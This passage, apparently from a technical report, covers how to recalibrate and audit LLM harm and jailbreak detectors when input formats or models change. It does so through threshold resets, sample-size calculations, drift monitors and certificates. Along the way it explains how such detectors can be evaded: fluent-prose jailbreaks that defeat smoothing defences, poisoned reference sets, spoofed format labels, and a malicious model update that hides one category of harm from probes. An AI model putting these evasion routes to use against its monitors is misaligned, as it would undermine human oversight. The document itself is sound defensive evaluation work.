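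The guarantees for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check depend on how the attacker disguises the request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested both defences against 100 jailbreaks written in fluent prose, which don't rely on a short suffix and keep their meaning when a few characters change. Averaged over six open models, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Erasing more text made no difference to the average. These results don't contradict the proofs, because the attacks don't use the edits the proofs cover.

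The averages come mostly from two models, because the other four refused every jailbreak even with no defence in place. With SmoothLLM, the jailbreak success rate rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 but fell from 56% to 49% on Granite. These changes are weak evidence that smoothing itself makes models easier to jailbreak, because they went in opposite directions and were among 30 comparisons of models and defences. Pratap and colleagues did not measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

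Researchers are still developing these methods. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with words of similar meaning, so its guarantee covers changes to only a few words. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adaptable rate. A guarantee limited to a few words would not cover a JSON wrapper or HTML tags spread through a page, even if the request inside stayed the same.

Removing parts of a text can also help detect attacks, though without a guarantee. Khan and Akhil P deleted every option name from a text and measured how much Laya's answer changed, since a large change suggests that an inserted name was influencing it. The check separated successful sentence attacks from unaltered texts with an AUROC of 0.95, but did no better than chance on character edits (0.46). Khan and Akhil P set its alarm threshold for 5% false alarms on familiar kinds of text, but the false alarm rate rose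 to 8% on a new list of options and texts in other languages. Three other checks with thresholds set in the same way had false alarm rates of 14% to 18%.

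## Can the threshold be reset after a shift, and what does that cost?

When a detector misses its target error rate after a shift, the easiest response is recalibration, which sets a new threshold from new scores without changing the rest of the detector. This works if the shift has moved the scores but harmful inputs still score higher than harmless ones. Even then, it restores only the false-positive rate. The detection rate may end up higher or lower than before the shift, so the operator has to measure it again.

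### The procedure and the labels it needs

1. Notice the shift. The flag rate, the distribution of scores and the mix of formats can all reveal a change without labels, although none of them shows what has happened to the error rates.
2. Gather harmless inputs in the new form. Somebody has to know that they are harmless, so this step needs labels of one class.
3. Run the detector on them. This needs no labels.
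4. Sort the scores and take the new threshold with the same rule that set the old one. This needs no labels either.
5. Measure the detection rate at the new threshold. This needs inputs in the new form that somebody has labelled as harmful.

How much work the second step takes depends on what has changed. If only the format has changed, an operator can convert the old calibration set to the new format and keep its labels, because the content is the same. If the traffic has drifted, the old inputs no longer represent what users send, so somebody has to collect and review new ones.

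Cisco, a networking and security company, gives a rule of thumb that a target false-alarm rate of p requires about 16/p harmless inputs. At that rate, n inputs produce about np false alarms, so the relative standard error of the measured rate is roughly 1/√(np). A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a range of plus or minus 50% requires 2/√(np) = 0.5, or np = 16. That means 1,600 harmless inputs for a 1% target and 16,000 for a 0.1% target. Even then, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs could flag anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

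The FPR after a reset varies more when the threshold is set on fewer samples. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% FPR 20 times, each time on a different random set of 200 samples, and measured the FPR on the other 800. The average was 4.8%, but individual results ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. A single reset on 200 inputs could therefore leave the FPR further from its target than the original shift did.

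Some operators use several thresholds on one score, such as blocking at an FPR of 0.1%, alerting at 1% and escalating at 10%. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes Cisco's method for resetting them together. The method converts each raw score into the FPR that a threshold at that score would have on harmless data, then maps that FPR to a fixed logarithmic scale. Each new version of the detector has its own conversion, so a customer who blocks at 0.50 on the fixed scale should see the same share of harmless requests blocked after an update. Cisco tested the method on credit card transactions rather than text. The method also assumes that harmless traffic stays fairly constant between calibration and use, so the conversion has to be refitted if users change what they send.

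### A frozen probe on an updated model

Shire and Kim measured the damage from a shift and the effect of resetting the threshold. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with a public successor and kept the probe and threshold. The study has 18 cases, covering 16 updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each case, they divided the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets in 1,000 ways and averaged the results.

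The table shows five of the cases. The second column gives the FPR after the update as a multiple of the FPR before it, at the old threshold.

| Update | FPR multiple | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
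| Llama 3 8B, base to chat model | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat models | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple is slightly higher than the ratio of those figures because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction across the 18 cases. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the rise in FPR.

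The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which were updates from a base model to a chat model. In the second nine, mostly updates between chat models, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The kind of update may not explain the difference, because the probes in the first group were run on raw prompts and most of those in the second were run on prompts in a chat template.

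The detection rate also rose in all ten cases that failed closed. In the only case that failed open, shown in the last row of the table, the probe flagged about one-eighteenth as many harmless prompts as before, and its detection rate halved.

Most of the change in FPR came from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to have the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. For the second group, they registered their predictions before they had any test scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, rescaling gave the multiple by which the FPR changed to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 combinations where the FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the success rates were 77.3% with both adjustments and 40.9% with the mean alone.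 These results explain the change but don't show that it can be forecast, because the calculation used the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it was reproducing.

### Checking the rate without new labels

An operator can use the same idea to check the FPR after a model update. Shire and Kim ran the stored calibration prompts through the new model, took the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimated the new FPR with the normal formula for a shifted score. The check raises an alarm if the estimate is at least double or at most half the old FPR. Shire and Kim compared this check with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update and layer.

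| Check | Damaging changes flagged | Other changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated FPR, from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

A change counted as damaging if it at least doubled or halved the true FPR. The AUROC check flags a change if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70, criteria borrowed from an earlier benchmark of probes. It missed nearly all the damaging changes. The general test of the score distribution raised false alarms on almost half of the changes that did little harm. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the normal formula, so an operator who has the prompts can skip the formula.

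Testing a threshold on one kind of harmless prompt may miss a rise in false positives on another. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.17 on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous but are innocent. An operator whose users often ask such questions would need similar prompts in the calibration set.

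### What the reset restores

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first group. Fresh harmless prompts from the same source worked about as well. The reset requires running the prompts through the new model once, with no new labels. But the operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model can't be reliably converted into scores from the new one.

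Resetting the threshold did not always return the detection rate to its earlier level. In the Mistral case in the first row of the table, the rate was 39.6% before the update and 79.1% after it, at a threshold that flagged 15% of harmless prompts. The reset lowered it to 35.1%. On a second set of prompts, the same update raised the rate from 71.3% to 89.4%, and the reset lowered it to 62.6%. In the other cases, the rate after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

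Resetting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic would avoid the work of finding harmless prompts, but the result would then depend on how common attacks are. One method adjusts the threshold so that the detector always flags the same share of traffic. Suppose that 1% of messages are harmful, the FPR is 1% and the detection rate is 40%. Out of 100,000 messages, the detector flags 990 harmless and 400 harmful ones, 1,390 in total. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the old threshold would flag 950 harmless and 2,000 harmful messages. To keep the total at 1,390, the method has to raise the threshold until more than half of these go unflagged. When Shire and Kim simulated this rise in the harmful share, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the detection rate fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%. When the harmful share stayed constant, the method kept the FPR close to its target.

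Another repair is to keep the threshold and rescale the probe's inputs to match their mean and spread in training. This worked when half the reference prompts were harmful, as in the training data. On live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it gave false positive rates of 4.7 to 24.4 times the target. The training mean lay between the two classes, so centring mostly harmless traffic on it raised the harmless prompts' scores.

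Using a trusted reference set also matters for security, because an attacker who slips a few hostile inputs into the set can raise the new threshold so far that the detector catches almost nothing.

The final step of the procedure, measuring detection, can expose damage that the label-free checks miss. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who supplies the model update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories tested, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs without triggering the AUROC or estimated-FPR checks. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss of detection each time. Shire and Kim designed this detection check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it.

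### From a changed model to a changed format

In this study the model changed while the prompts stayed fixed, so the evidence applies to format changes by analogy. Both kinds of change give the same harmless content new scores, and an operator can respond by rescoring that content and taking a new quantile as the threshold. But a model update affects all traffic at once, while a new format may affect only part of it. The results also provide little evidence of how far JSON or HTML would move a score.

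Three of the updates are closer to a format change because they also altered the chat template or the default system message. When the probe averaged over the user's tokens, the FPR at least doubled in two of the three. When it used the last token of the template, the FPR at least halved in two and changed less than twofold in the third. The layer and regularisation strength were also selected again for this second version, so token position may not be the only cause of the difference. An operator should probably not assume that a template change will affect two probes the same way just because they monitor the same model.

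### What a live monitor notices and misses

Shire and Kim recommend measuring the FPR again after every model update. Live traffic can also drift between updates, so it has to be monitored. Leong's monitor of recent scores uses the same statistic that raised many unnecessary alarms in the comparison of checks. In 800 simulated runs with four classifiers, it never missed a shift outright. But 106 runs did not count as detections, because the monitor had already raised an alarm before the shift or also raised one on a matching stream with no shift. The false-alarm rate on the streams with no shift ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

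The number of inputs needed to trigger an alarm also depended on the classifier. With one small text classifier, the monitor needed about 24 inputs to detect a switch to known jailbreaks. With Llama Guard, it needed about 94 to detect harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole.

Leong tested wrappers by accident, placing harmful passages inside long harmless documents that the software then cut after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two-thirds of them. The monitor still raised alarms, after 25 to 47 inputs on average. The result is only suggestive because the other third did contain harmful text, but it illustrates why an alarm from such a monitor can't be read as evidence of attacks.

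The monitor did worst against inputs that an attacker had optimised to look safe. Leong tested the monitor on one classifier with 22 prompts whose suffixes had already fooled that classifier. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the prompts scored about 0.01, as harmless ones do, so the monitor had little change in the distribution to detect.

Gradual or partial shifts can also go undetected. In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor detected the change in four runs out of five only when at least 20% of the inputs came from the new source. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, matched that detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 inputs. A monitor of recent scores might therefore miss a JSON format used for a tenth of traffic. However, an operator can usually count formats directly and compare the flag rate in each.

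### Reweighting old data

Once the monitor raises an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt without new labels. It gives each input a set of plausible labels, which may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and aims to include the correct label 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system gives no verdict. To adapt, it trains a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then gives more weight to the old inputs that most resemble the new ones.

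Reweighting requires some old inputs that resemble the new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every old input received the same minimum weight and the reweighting did nothing useful. The share of sets containing the correct label rose by at most 10 percentage points, and part of that gain came from a detail of the formula. An entirely new format could cause the same problem. If the stored inputs are all plain text and the new ones are all JSON, no weighting can make the stored inputs represent the new ones.

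Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the two groups harder to separate. After a switch to known jailbreaks, the compression raised the share of sets that included the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But every calibration input was harmless and every later input was harmful, so the experiment changed the mix of classes along with the text. Leong also did not measure how often the system withheld a verdict, and a system can include the correct label more often just by listing both labels more often.

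### Shifts in class shares and shifts in meaning

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of shift that Leong's experiment combined. It studies certified selective prediction, in which a system acts only on outputs that score above a threshold, and a statistical bound limits the share of errors among those outputs. In the relevant experiment, a classifier sorted users' requests by intent, and some requests were out of scope, meaning they fit none of its intent categories.

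The researchers first raised the out-of-scope share to 30%, without changing the requests within the in-scope or out-of-scope group. With the old threshold, accuracy among the outputs the system acted on fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data by the exact new shares restored it to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, accuracy was 86.7% and the system acted on 68.7% of requests.

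Next, they kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct answers into errors, to imitate a change in what an input means. Comparing old and new requests cannot reveal such a change. When 5% of these answers became wrong, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests that the system handled. At 10%, no threshold passed the certification test, so the system handled no requests. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic was too slow to help. For a change of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within the test period in only 11.3% of runs.

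A harm detector's FPR is a share of harmless inputs, so more attacks alone do not change it. A change in the mix of harmless formats does, but an operator who knows the FPR in each format can calculate the new overall FPR as a weighted average, without new labels. If a moderation policy started to forbid something it used to allow, that would be a change in meaning. The detector would give the same text the same score, but the correct verdict would have changed, and the operator would need new labels to count the resulting errors.

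### When no threshold separates the requests

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on a shift that recalibration cannot repair. The probes, one for each of five language models, were trained to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests, then applied it to 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt that program for an attack.

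The table gives the range over the five models.

| Measure | Broad test data | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Detection rate | 94.4–97.8% | 94.3–100% |
| FPR | 0–1.2% | 68.6–98.6% |

With thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the FPR and the miss rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the model updates, this shift showed up clearly in the AUROC, so the AUROC is still useful for detecting damage that a new threshold can't fix.

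The probes still scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but a single threshold has to work across topics. Suppose two requests about malware score 5 and 4, and two about fraud score 3 and 2, with the harmful one higher each time. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request.

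Other probes trained on the same broad data instead missed many positives, with detection rates between 20.0% and 67.1% and FPRs of at most 21.4%. Training new probes on matched pairs worked better. On three of the models, these probes had an average error of 3.6% to 11.4% on pairs they had not seen, and an AUROC of at least 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original probes had not learned to detect it. Unlike simply resetting the threshold, training new probes requires labelled examples of both classes.

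Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz labelled them by hand. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels, and removing the disputed pairs had little effect on the results. The set is small, but the same pattern appeared in three other collections with 380 pairs in total.

### One threshold or several

Even when a reset can work, an operator with mixed traffic has to decide whose inputs the new threshold should fit. Suppose 90% of harmless traffic is plain text with an FPR of 1%, and 10% is JSON with an FPR of 10%. Out of 100,000 harmless messages, the detector flags 900 in plain text and 1,000 in JSON. The overall FPR is only 1.9%, but more than half of the false alarms fall on JSON users.

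This comparison of the remedies assumes that scores in each format are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful plain-text messages score 3 higher on average than harmless ones. An FPR of 10% then means that JSON raises harmless scores by 1.04. The table has two columns for detection in JSON, the first for the case where JSON raises harmful scores by the same amount and the second for the case where it leaves them unchanged.

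| Policy | FPR, plain | FPR, JSON | FPR, overall | Detection, plain | Detection, JSON (harmful scores rise) | Detection, JSON (they do not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.9% | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| One reset threshold | 0.46% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 65% | 92% | 65% |
| One per format | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 75% | 36% |
| Strictest for all | 0.04% | 1.0% | 0.13% | 36% | 75% | 36% |

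A single reset threshold meets the overall target, but 590 of the 1,000 false alarms still affect JSON users. Plain-text users get fewer false alarms than before, but the detector was already working as intended on plain text. It now catches 65% of attacks in that format instead of 75%, so an attacker would choose it.

Setting a separate threshold for each format equalizes the false alarm rate across formats. If harmful and harmless scores rise together, an attacker also gains nothing by switching formats. But if JSON raises only the harmless scores, the higher JSON threshold lets almost two-thirds of JSON attacks through. The harmless inputs used for the reset can't show which case applies, so the procedure ends with a test on harmful inputs in each format.

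Applying the strictest threshold to all formats is simple and limits false alarms in every group. In this example it reduces false alarms to 134 in 100,000, far below the target, but loses more than half of the detections in plain text. It makes sense only where a false alarm does much more harm than a missed attack, or where the formats differ little.

Separate thresholds also let an attacker exploit how the software decides an input's format. If the software trusts a declared label, an attacker can mark plain text as JSON. The text is then judged against the JSON threshold, which is higher because JSON inputs score higher, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 36%. The operator can reduce this risk by identifying the format from the input itself and applying the lower plain-text threshold to anything ambiguous, so that more of those inputs are flagged.

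Every extra threshold needs its own calibration data. Cisco's rule requires about 1,600 harmless inputs per format for a 1% target. If JSON makes up a tenth of harmless traffic, an operator would have to sample about 16,000 live messages to get that many in JSON. Converting stored messages to JSON would avoid most of the wait.

Certifying each group separately takes even more labels, because all the certificates have to hold at once. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labelled outputs give an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% are correct, when 95% really are. One group needs 179, while fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. The gap between the actual accuracy and the 90% target affects these numbers far more than the number of groups does. If only 91% of the outputs are correct, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Pooling rare formats would require fewer labels,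 but the pooled rate could again hide one format whose users get most of the false alarms.

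## How should an audit test whether a threshold survives?

An auditor tests a threshold by keeping it and the detector fixed while measuring error rates in many input formats. The order of the steps matters because choices made after seeing the scores can make a weak detector look good.

1. Freeze the detector, including its instructions, parser, token limit, chat template and threshold. Write down the highest acceptable FPR and the lowest acceptable detection rate.
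2. List the formats in recent traffic, with their shares, and add those an opponent could use.
3. State why each format leaves the content unchanged, and have people check a sample of converted items against the originals.
4. Render one set of harmless items and one set of harmful items in every format.
5. Score all of them through the software that handles live traffic.
6. Report the FPR and detection rate for each format, the worst format for each rate, and the means weighted by traffic.

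### Listing formats and checking content

A random sample of 3,000 recent messages has a 95% chance of including any given format that makes up 0.1% of traffic. An opponent's formats may not be in the logs, so the auditor has to collect them from published attacks and from whatever the software accepts, such as invisible characters or a false source label. Formats can also be layered, so four kinds of markup, three serialisations, four wrappers and three templates make 144 combinations. An auditor might test each option alone and then a random selection of combinations.

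Software can check some conversions for lost text. If a program can recover the original characters exactly from a JSON record, the conversion has removed nothing. It may still have added something, such as the claim about a university course in the test of Llama Guard 4, so the written justification has to cover additions too.

Removed markup can't be recovered from the stripped text, so reviewers have to compare the two versions for changes in meaning. If they check 100 random pairs and find none, the true share of changed items could still be as high as 3%, which is enough to distort a test of a 1% FPR. Reviewers should therefore also read every harmless item that the detector flags in one format but not in another, without knowing which version it flagged.

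Converting the same items to every format produces some combinations that never occur in deployment, such as a poem inside a server log. To predict the false-positive rate in deployment, the auditor also needs harmless items that originally arrived in each format.

### What to count as one item

If one alarm blocks a whole conversation, the auditor should measure the FPR per conversation, which the FPR per message doesn't determine. Gao shows that with n checks and an FPR of p per check, the chance of at least one false alarm ranges from p, if the alarms always occur together, to np (capped at 100%), if they never do. At 1% per message and 20 messages per conversation, the range is 1% to 20%. Gao therefore takes the highest score among each unit's harmless parts and sets the threshold using those maxima.

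The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Gao regrouped the recorded runs of the AgentDojo test and set a new threshold for each grouping. For a monitor that read only the visible text, the detection rate at a 5% target was 35.7% with one attempt per case and 5.3% with ten. These rates are imprecise because they come from 14 and 38 unsafe cases, respectively. Gao had chosen the ten-attempt unit beforehand and kept it as the main result.

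Related messages also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If each user contributes m messages and the verdicts on one user's messages have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of messages divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 users, 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 345 independent ones. The simplest solution is to draw one message per user at random.

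### Changed verdicts and repeated scores

Suppose a detector flags 15 of 1,874 harmless items as plain text and 25 as JSON. If these were two separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With the same items in both formats, the auditor can instead look only at the verdicts that changed. Say the detector flagged 12 items only as JSON and two only as plain text. If the format had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

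2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1) + C(14, 2)] / 2^14 = 1.3%.

With twelve formats, the auditor makes eleven such comparisons with plain text. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.45% for each, so a p-value of 1.3% is no longer convincing evidence of an effect. This test only shows whether the format changes verdicts. A clear effect can still leave the FPR within its limit, so the auditor also needs a bound on the FPR.

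For a prompted judge, the auditor should also score some items several times to measure the noise floor, because scores can vary even at temperature zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) lists the way a provider batches requests as one cause of this variation.

Repeated scoring can't replace more items. If p_i is the chance that the detector flags harmless item i, the variance of the FPR measured on n independent items, with k scores each, is

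[Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i))/k] / n.

For a deterministic detector the second term is zero, so scoring each item ten times adds no information. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models, published in February 2026, separates the same two sources of variation. It also distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, which is what an operator usually cares about.

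### A worked example with twelve formats

Suppose an operator aims for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and treats anything above 2% as a failure. The auditor wants 95% confidence in the results for all twelve formats together, so each format gets an error allowance of 5%/12, or 0.417%. A format passes if a detector with a true FPR of 2% would have at most a 0.417% chance of raising as few false alarms as the audit found, or fewer.

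If the auditor allows no false alarms, 0.98^n must be at most 0.00417, so the audit needs at least 272 harmless items per format. But a good detector with a true FPR of 1% would pass this test only 6.5% of the time, because 0.99^272 is 0.065.

A larger sample leaves room for some alarms. For an 80% chance of passing at a true FPR of 1%, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(2.638 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / 0.01]²,

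or about 2,050 items. The exact binomial calculation requires slightly fewer.

| Harmless items per format | Alarms allowed | Chance that one format passes at a true FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 272 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 1,874 | 22 | 81% |
| 3,300 | 45 | 98% |

The 81% chance of passing applies to a single format. If results were independent across formats, the chance of passing all twelve would be 0.81^12, or about 8%. The true chance is probably higher, because the same items appear in every format and the results are therefore likely to be correlated. Under independence, an 80% chance of passing all twelve would require about 3,300 items per format. Each item needs labelling only once, because it keeps its label when converted.

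A format can also miss the pass mark without clearly failing. If the detector flags 31 of 1,874 items, the measured FPR is 1.65%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. The auditor should report this format as undecided. Adding items until it passes would invalidate the error allowance, unless the auditor had planned for extra rounds.

The auditor needs to divide the allowance by twelve if they will certify whichever formats pass. If they will certify nothing unless all twelve pass, an allowance of 5% per format is enough, because a detector with one bad format can be certified only if that format passes its own test. The zero-alarm minimum then falls to 149 items.

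The highest measured rate also tends to exceed the true worst rate. If the true FPR were 1% in all twelve formats, the highest of twelve independent measurements on 1,874 items each would average about 1.4%. To estimate the traffic-weighted mean FPR, the auditor can add up, for each item, the traffic shares of the formats in which it raised an alarm, then average these totals. The spread of the totals gives a standard error that accounts for the reuse of each item across formats.

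### A certified threshold may detect almost nothing

A bound on false alarms requires only harmless items, so it can't show that the detector catches attacks. Gao set thresholds for a 5% target on four tasks, and the table shows the main probe's results on each.

| What the probe predicts | Harmless calibration units | 95% bound on FPR | Measured FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
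| Refusal by the model | 372 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Agent obeys an injection | 100 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Browser agent fails its task | 23 | none | no threshold | no threshold |

In the injection test, the probe raised no false alarms on 75 harmless cases but caught only two of 38 unsafe ones (95% interval for the detection rate, 0.6% to 17.8%). More calibration data could have tightened the bound on false alarms, but it wouldn't have made unsafe cases score higher than harmless ones. Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both a 5% and a 10% target, and no probe met that requirement.

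An audit therefore needs independent harmful items in every format too. If a detector catches 160 of 200 in one format, its measured detection rate is 80%, but with a 0.417% allowance for error, the true rate could be as low as about 72%. For the limits on false alarms and detection to all hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to divide the 5% allowance for error by 24 instead of 12.

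### When to repeat the audit, and who holds the items

A change to anything the auditor froze should trigger a new audit. A new audit should also take place when a new format exceeds a stated share of traffic, one format's flag rate jumps, a new group of users arrives, or someone publishes a new way to disguise attacks. Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. The International Network warns that providers may serve a model with different compression or a misconfigured chat template. The label-free checks used after model updates can detect some of these changes between audits.

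Some detectors are updated too often to audit manually each time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds newly found jailbreaks to its classifiers' training data and updates the classifiers every 24 hours. A certificate for one version would expire within a day, so the developer would need software that rescores a stored set of items after every update.

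Repeated use makes test items less reliable, because developers adjust their detectors in response to the results. Gao points out that the statistical bound doesn't cover a series of redeployments where each depends on the results of the last. An operator could use one set of items for daily checks and have someone else keep a second set for certification.

Having an outside party hold the test items also helps to keep them out of training data. In the refusal benchmark, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. Excluding them lowered the probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 70.7%, but the overlap could have had a much larger effect. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which developers volunteer models for testing on blind data in a closed environment. An auditor could hold test items for detectors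 in the same way.

An outside auditor usually can't see private traffic, and an operator that runs the test on its own servers can see the test items. One solution is for the operator to supply the formats, their traffic shares and the conversion software, while the auditor supplies the content. The auditor would retire any item that had passed through the operator's servers.

### What a certificate should state

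A certificate should give enough detail for a reader to tell whether it covers a particular message. This is an invented example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 3.2, with its instructions, parser, chat template and token limit |
| Threshold | 0.87 |
| Population | English messages to a customer-support assistant in August 2026, one per user |
| Formats | Twelve named formats, with the conversion software |
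| False alarms | FPR at most 2% in every format, with 95% joint confidence; at most 22 of 1,874 items flagged in each |
| Detection | At least 72% in every format, with separate 95% joint confidence; at least 160 of 200 attacks caught in each |
| Traffic-weighted FPR | 0.9% (95% interval 0.5% to 1.3%) |
| Audit date | 15 September 2026 |
| Expiry | Any change to the detector or threshold, or 15 March 2027 |

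The population entry should name the harmful items as well, because a detection rate measured on one collection of attacks may not hold for another. Gao would also record what information the detector had, at what point it read the input, how well a simpler detector performed with the same information, and what each alarm costs.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers parts of this audit. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and justify the conclusion that all this is sufficient. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence. An audit by format could be part of that evidence, but the five steps don't mention error rates or formats.

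The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the test requests being representative of what users ask. Its main measurement is how long testers need to get around the safeguards. A detector that missed attacks in HTML would do badly if a tester thought to try it, but the measurement doesn't count false alarms.

The International Network's document deals mainly with what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards, but much of its advice would still improve an audit. It recommends calculating the sample size in advance, reporting uncertainty, using worst-case statistics to assess risk, and recording the model version, provider and prompt templates. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results also hold in real-world conditions. Testing a detector on other input formats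 would be one way to check this.

In January 2026, NIST published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that prompt format can introduce variation that a statistical analysis leaves out. The Princeton researchers recommend measuring this variation by rewording prompts, changing data formats and reordering fields. They also recommend repeating each task, which they did five times in their own tests. Their evidence concerns how reliably agents complete tasks, but the method would suit detectors too.

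In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI makes the closest recommendation on error rates. It asks developers to report false positive rates on benign prompts and to assess safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration. Configurations could use different wrappers or templates, so separate assessments would reveal some effects of format. GovAI also states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

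### Formats that nobody listed

One objection to this kind of audit is that no list of formats can be complete, because developers keep inventing wrappers. An attacker will also look for a format the auditor missed. A detector certified on twelve formats could still have much higher error rates on a thirteenth.

An operator can partly address the problem of untested formats by restricting what the detector receives. If the software converts every input to a certified format and rejects or reviews anything it can't convert, the list of certified formats covers everything that gets through. This works better for serialisation and templates, which the operator controls, than for free text, where users can write almost any markup. It also inconveniences harmless users with unusual formats.

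The auditor can also estimate how well a threshold carries over to an unfamiliar format. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) designed such a test for monitors of image classifiers in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. They used nine threats, including blur, pixelation and deliberate attacks, and left each out in turn when setting the threshold. An auditor could set a threshold on eleven of the twelve formats, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each format. If three of the twelve exceeded the FPR limit when left out, the operator should expect some new formats to exceed it as well.

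If software can generate formats at random, the auditor can also estimate what share of them stay within the limit. Suppose 59 independently drawn formats all do, with enough items tested in each to make measurement error negligible. The auditor can then claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the formats the software generates would stay within the limit. But an attacker doesn't choose formats at random and could look for one among the remaining 5% or outside the generator's range. To find those formats, the audit needs people or software actively trying to get past the detector.
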